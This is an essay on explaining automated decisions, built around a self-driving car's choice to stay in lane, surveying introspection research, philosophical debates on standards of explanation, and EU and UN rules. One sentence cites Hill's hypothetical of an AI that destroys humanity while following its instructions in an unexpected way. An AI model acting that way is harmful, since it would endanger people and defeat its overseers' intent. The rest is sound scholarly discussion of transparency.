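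Testing whether a judge can predict the system's behaviour gives better evidence, but the result depends on the judge. When Hong and Roth used language models as judges, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge by about 0.31 and of a stronger one by about 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger judge could already predict many of the answers, so it had less room to improve. Post hoc explanations helped both judges slightly more than chains of thought did.

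Explanations may have raised the weaker judge's score partly by leading it to guess more often, rather than by improving its predictions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The judges first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so the low score probably includes questions on which the weaker judge made no guess.

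A passenger differs from both judges. She knows less than a strong language model about how AI systems tend to behave, so an explanation that adds nothing for a strong judge might still help her. She might also be unable to follow a detailed explanation while the car is moving, even if it helps the judge. Researchers can't tell from a judge's predictions whether she would take over in time. To find that out, they have to test drivers.

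## What standard to apply: human practice, the asker's purpose and the law

If a person had been driving, the passenger would probably have accepted "There was a van coming" without asking for tests. Some philosophers think she should hold the car to the same standard. They base this partly on experiments suggesting that people are often wrong about why they did something.

### How well people explain their own choices

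In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, so position must have influenced many of them, but nobody gave it as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

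In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such questions, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. The experiment therefore shows that some students overlooked a cause of their answers, but it can't identify which students did.

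Nisbett and Wilson also recount an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped them, even when Maier pressed them. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a useless hint, and all of them said that this had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

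Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what caused their choices. They work out which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, and are right when the plausible cause is the real one. The best evidence is that outsiders make the same mistakes. In one experiment, students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it thought it had made the scene more moving, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

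Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that introspection should tell us about the process of deciding, not what caused it. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt silkier without knowing why it felt that way. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what caused the choice, since the causes include the position of the stockings.

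People will even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent including those they reported later. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman.

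In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect, called *choice blindness*, when they secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Choice blindness shows that a confident, specific reason can be a rationalisation, but not that most ordinary reasons are, because people are ordinarily explaining a choice they did make. Even in the photograph experiment, a few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen.

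More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In the first studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes, or between two films, that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

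Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights from someone else's choices. These observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that others can't infer from watching them, which contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that even correct reports are educated guesses. But the task made self-knowledge easier, because the possible causes were on the screen and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A driver who stays in lane because of a van is in a similar position, while one who does so out of tiredness or habit may be more like the shopper with the stockings.

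In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed in six features and reported how much weight they gave each one. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate. So a machine's stated reasons aren't always less faithful than a person's, although success with six listed features is little evidence that a self-driving car can accurately report its reasons for a manoeuvre.

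### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that we risk holding automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They saw no good reason to demand more from a machine if we let judges and doctors decide on hunches and explain their decisions afterwards.

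Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that it is enough for an explanation to describe a machine's goals and reasons, as we do for people, provided that it is brief and helps people predict what the machine will do. This draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims only that something in a machine can play the same part in an explanation as beliefs do, not that machines literally have beliefs.

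Brevity matters because detail can hide the point. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that mattered to most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. A similar explanation for the car would be that it expected the van to hit it and aims to avoid collisions.

An explanation must be more than plausible to meet this standard. Zerilli says that to know why something was done, we need to know that the factors in the explanation actually influenced it, and uses prediction to check this. But the predictions need only be clearly better than chance and no worse than those people can make from human reasons, so a false explanation can pass. In Rudin's example of a system that uses age and criminal history but not race, Zerilli grants that citing race would be somewhat misleading, yet calls the explanation valuable if it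 predicts the scores. By the same standard, if a car stays in lane for its exit, "because of a van" would be a valuable explanation as long as nobody tested it on an empty road, where the car would stay in lane anyway.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, such as when a machine relies on a correlation that nobody understands. A system might find that people with asthma recover better from pneumonia, when the real cause is that hospitals treat them more aggressively. Malfunctions also need a deeper explanation, and this exception is broader than it seems because people often ask why a machine did something to find out whether it has malfunctioned. When Kenny and colleagues' car stopped beside a traffic cone, "it expected to hit a stopped vehicle" was brief and described the planner correctly, but the engineers still had to find out why the car detected a vehicle there.

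Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason influences a person's later decisions but not a machine's. A manager who tells an applicant "We need more experience" has made a commitment, and will tend to apply the same rule to the next applicant to avoid looking inconsistent. Even if the reason described the first decision poorly, it helps others predict later ones. A program that explains another program's outputs has no such effect on later outputs. If the car's display gives the van as the reason for a decision, that doesn't make the planner drive more cautiously around vans.

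Peters claims only that this makes people more transparent in some cases. Developers can also imitate part of the effect. Foutter and colleagues, for example, trained a driving model to plan paths that fit its stated reasons. But they did that before the car was on the road, whereas a person can take on a commitment during a conversation.

Hill replies differently in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Even if people and machines are equally opaque, people's hidden processes are much alike and have changed little over a long time, so we know roughly what could lie behind a person's bad explanation. Machines learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes could be much stranger. Hill's examples range from new forms of discrimination to an AI that destroys humanity while following its instructions in an unexpected way.

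This argument is persuasive about unfamiliar failures. A human driver who says there was a van may really have been tired or nervous, but is unlikely to have mistaken a traffic cone for a vehicle. The argument is less persuasive about uniformity. A million cars with the same planner are more alike than a million drivers, so finding out what the planner responds to is more important, because all the cars will share any fault, but it is also easier, because a test on one car applies to the others until the next software update.

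Human officials also work within institutions that can question and overrule them. Peters reports the philosopher Maclure's argument that these checks can make up for the limits of individual self-knowledge. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, favours holding public agencies that use AI to the standard of explanation that already applies to human officials, because the agency then remains fully responsible and people can question its decision in ordinary language. The car's manufacturer can also be made to answer, although nobody can question the car itself in this way.

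Perhaps the best argument for holding machines to a stricter standard than people is that machines can meet it. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across a group, and could not have repeated one shopper's choice with the stockings rearranged and her memory wiped. An engineer can rerun the car's decision as often as necessary, with and without the van. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* makes a similar point about discrimination. The cause of unequal outcomes is nearly impossible to isolate in a person's overall judgement, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions. It would be odd to reject an easy test of a machine because no such test exists for people.

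### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people subject to an automated decision need a justification rather than the explanation that the debate has focused on. A justification gives good reasons for the decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. They argue that current methods of explaining complex models after the fact are meant to identify the reasons that produced the decision, but usually fail to. A justification doesn't have to identify those reasons, so it does no harm to produce it afterwards.

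Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with appeal courts. An American appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether they are legally sound. She doesn't try to discover, for example, whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Babic and colleagues also point out that people trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Trials and regulators have given people good reason to trust it.

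Understanding a system doesn't make it acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent program for allocating donated organs that lowers patients' chances of getting one if they drive a red sports car. They also imagine a waiting list that puts 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. The patient in 57th place, who is one of the younger Black patients, could be told exactly what caused the ranking and still have grounds to complain.

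They are right that an explanation can't settle whether a decision was fair. A justification can't replace an explanation either, as the car's decision shows. In the case where the car stays in its lane only for the exit, pulling out would be dangerous, so "A van was coming up fast" completely justifies staying, but it doesn't explain why the car stayed.

The next day, the car comes up behind another lorry on a stretch with no exit, and another van is closing in the left lane. Nothing in the planner keeps the car in its lane, so the car pulls out. The engineers could have fixed the planner overnight if they had known that the van played no part in the first decision, but even a hundred justified decisions near exits would not have revealed the fault.

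Babic and colleagues say that a system must be reliable as well as justifiable to deserve trust, so they might answer that such a planner isn't reliable. But someone has to establish whether it is. Paracetamol has been used for decades in conditions much like those in which people will take it next, but a car meets new combinations of roads and vehicles every day. Knowing what the car's decisions depend on is one of the few ways to judge how it will handle them.

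Their own examples also show that causes can matter. They concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. Whether this undermines the policy, they say, may depend on what caused those decisions. It might not if the White patients were sicker, but it might if doctors had failed to recognise how ill the Black patients were.

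Babic and colleagues don't want machines to write justifications, because weighing values is a job for people. On their view, the sentence on the car's display would not be a justification. The designers would have to justify the planner's general policy, such as refusing any lane change with more than a 1 in 200 chance of a collision. That seems sensible for driving, where decisions come too fast for anyone to defend each one. Babic and colleagues say something similar about automated trading, and suggest that for many other decisions people should be able to request a justification rather than receive one automatically.

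*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that good results are not enough, because fair procedure requires someone to be able to explain high-risk decisions. It concludes that AI should support the people who decide rather than leave them to check its outputs. This could work for a loan, but in a self-driving car nobody has time to take over the decision, so the explanation has to come from tests and records of the machine.

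### What a passenger, an engineer and a crash investigator need

Suppose the lorry brakes hard and the car runs into the back of it, just after displaying "I did not change lanes because of a risk of collision". The passenger, an engineer at the manufacturer and a crash investigator all ask why the car didn't move over. The displayed sentence contains the same five claims for all three people, but each person needs different evidence for them.

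| Claim | Passenger | Engineer | Crash investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes was an option | can usually take it on trust | the stored list of candidate paths | the same list, from a secure log |
| It would have risked a collision | the mirror or a screen | the recorded scene | evidence from outside the car as well |
| The system predicted this | can usually take it on trust | the stored forecast | the forecast as it stood at the time |
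| The prediction made the car stay | tests by someone else before the car went on sale | reruns with the forecast overwritten | reruns with the software version in the crash |
| The listener understands the words correctly | tests on people like her | agreed definitions | what she took the words to mean, if she acted on them |

The passenger needs the last two claims most, because they determine what she will expect next time. She can't check them while the car is moving, so she has to rely on someone having checked them across many scenes. She doesn't need a detailed explanation of this particular decision. A car that gives the right reason in 99 scenes out of 100 would serve her well, as long as the exceptions aren't the dangerous scenes.

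For the engineer, finding that a claim is false is often the most useful result, because it helps locate the fault. The fault is in the part of the planner that generates candidate paths if the lane change was never among them, or in the scoring if the lane change was there but the forecast had no effect on its score. The engineer can also work directly from the numbers, without a verbal explanation.

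The investigator needs a correct explanation of this one decision, and can't assume that the car's records describe the road correctly. If a camera on a bridge shows that the van was dropping back, the left lane was free and a false forecast may have kept the car in the path of the crash. If the van was closing fast, moving over could have caused a worse crash, and the investigator should ask instead why the car was following the lorry so closely. In either case, an average of 99 correct explanations in 100 wouldn't show whether this one is correct.

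A log has a clear advantage over a human driver's testimony because the forecast the car stored doesn't change after the crash. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) found in three experiments with 500 people that knowing the outcome distorts people's memory of decisions they made only minutes before. People filled the gaps with what they thought they would have decided and what they would decide now. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards can be distorted too, especially if the model knows that the car crashed.

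How much detail each person needs depends largely on what they can change. Cardiff University's article on meaningful explanation suggests looking for the "ideal point of intervention", the change to the input that would have led to the result the person wanted. A job applicant can use being told that more experience in the service industry would have raised their ranking, but not that one neuron sent a signal to another. The ideal point varies from person to person, since some house buyers can easily double their deposit but most cannot.

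By this test, the engineer should hear about the collision penalty, because she can lower it. The passenger can only take over or decide not to use the car on certain roads, so she should hear about the van and any conditions in which the car might miss one. The test works less well for the investigator, who has to decide who or what was at fault and may have nothing to change. Leaving a cause out of the investigator's explanation because nobody in the car could have changed it would be a serious omission.

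### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring an explanation of what actually caused a decision. As *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

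The EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

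The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This would answer a what-if question of the kind Woodward had in mind. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out citing a good reason that played no part in the decision. A company could still choose which what-if to report, and might prefer to mention a customer's income rather than their address. If it claims that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore check whether the explanation is faithful.

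Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a company or public body uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a person takes the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

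The wording leaves unclear whether those elements must be the ones that influenced the system's output. A bank might explain a refusal by saying that the system's score counted heavily and that the applicant's debts were high, without knowing whether the debts had lowered the score. That would accurately describe the system's role and reasonably justify the refusal, but it would not faithfully explain the score. Canada's Bill C-27, which never became law, was more explicit. Babic and colleagues quote its requirement to give the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", and doubt that anyone could meet it for a large language model.

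Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. Most of those duties are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 86, so a lawyer could argue that the article already applies. But a right to ask about high-risk systems will have little force until the rules for those systems take effect.

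Neither right would help the passenger behind the lorry. The GDPR right applies to decisions about a person that are based on their personal data, and Article 86 doesn't cover driving a car. Cars have their own safety rules, which mostly concern what the car does and what it records.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that drive themselves in motorway lanes, requires a data recorder. The recorder must log when the system switches on or off, starts an emergency manoeuvre or asks the driver to take over, among other events. For some events it must also store a reason from a fixed list. For example, the system might ask the driver to take over because of a system failure or because the driver has unfastened the seat belt. These entries help to establish whether the person or the system was driving. A decision to stay in lane isn't one of the listed events,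 so the recorder doesn't have to store a reason for it.

In the United States, the federal road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. The reports describe the crash and what the vehicle was doing beforehand, but companies don't have to explain what caused the vehicle's decisions.

| Rule | What it requires | Must it give the actual causal basis? | Does it cover the lane decision? |
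|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | how personal data led to the result | yes, in a short and selective form | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | unclear | no |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | a record of listed events, some with a category of reason | only for some events, and only as a category | no |
| US crash reporting | an account of the crash | no | only as part of a reportable crash |

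The IEEE transparency standard goes further, since one of its higher levels calls for a log of reasons, but it is voluntary. After the crash behind the lorry, an investigator who wanted to know whether the car had stayed in its lane because of the van would therefore depend largely on what the manufacturer had decided to store.
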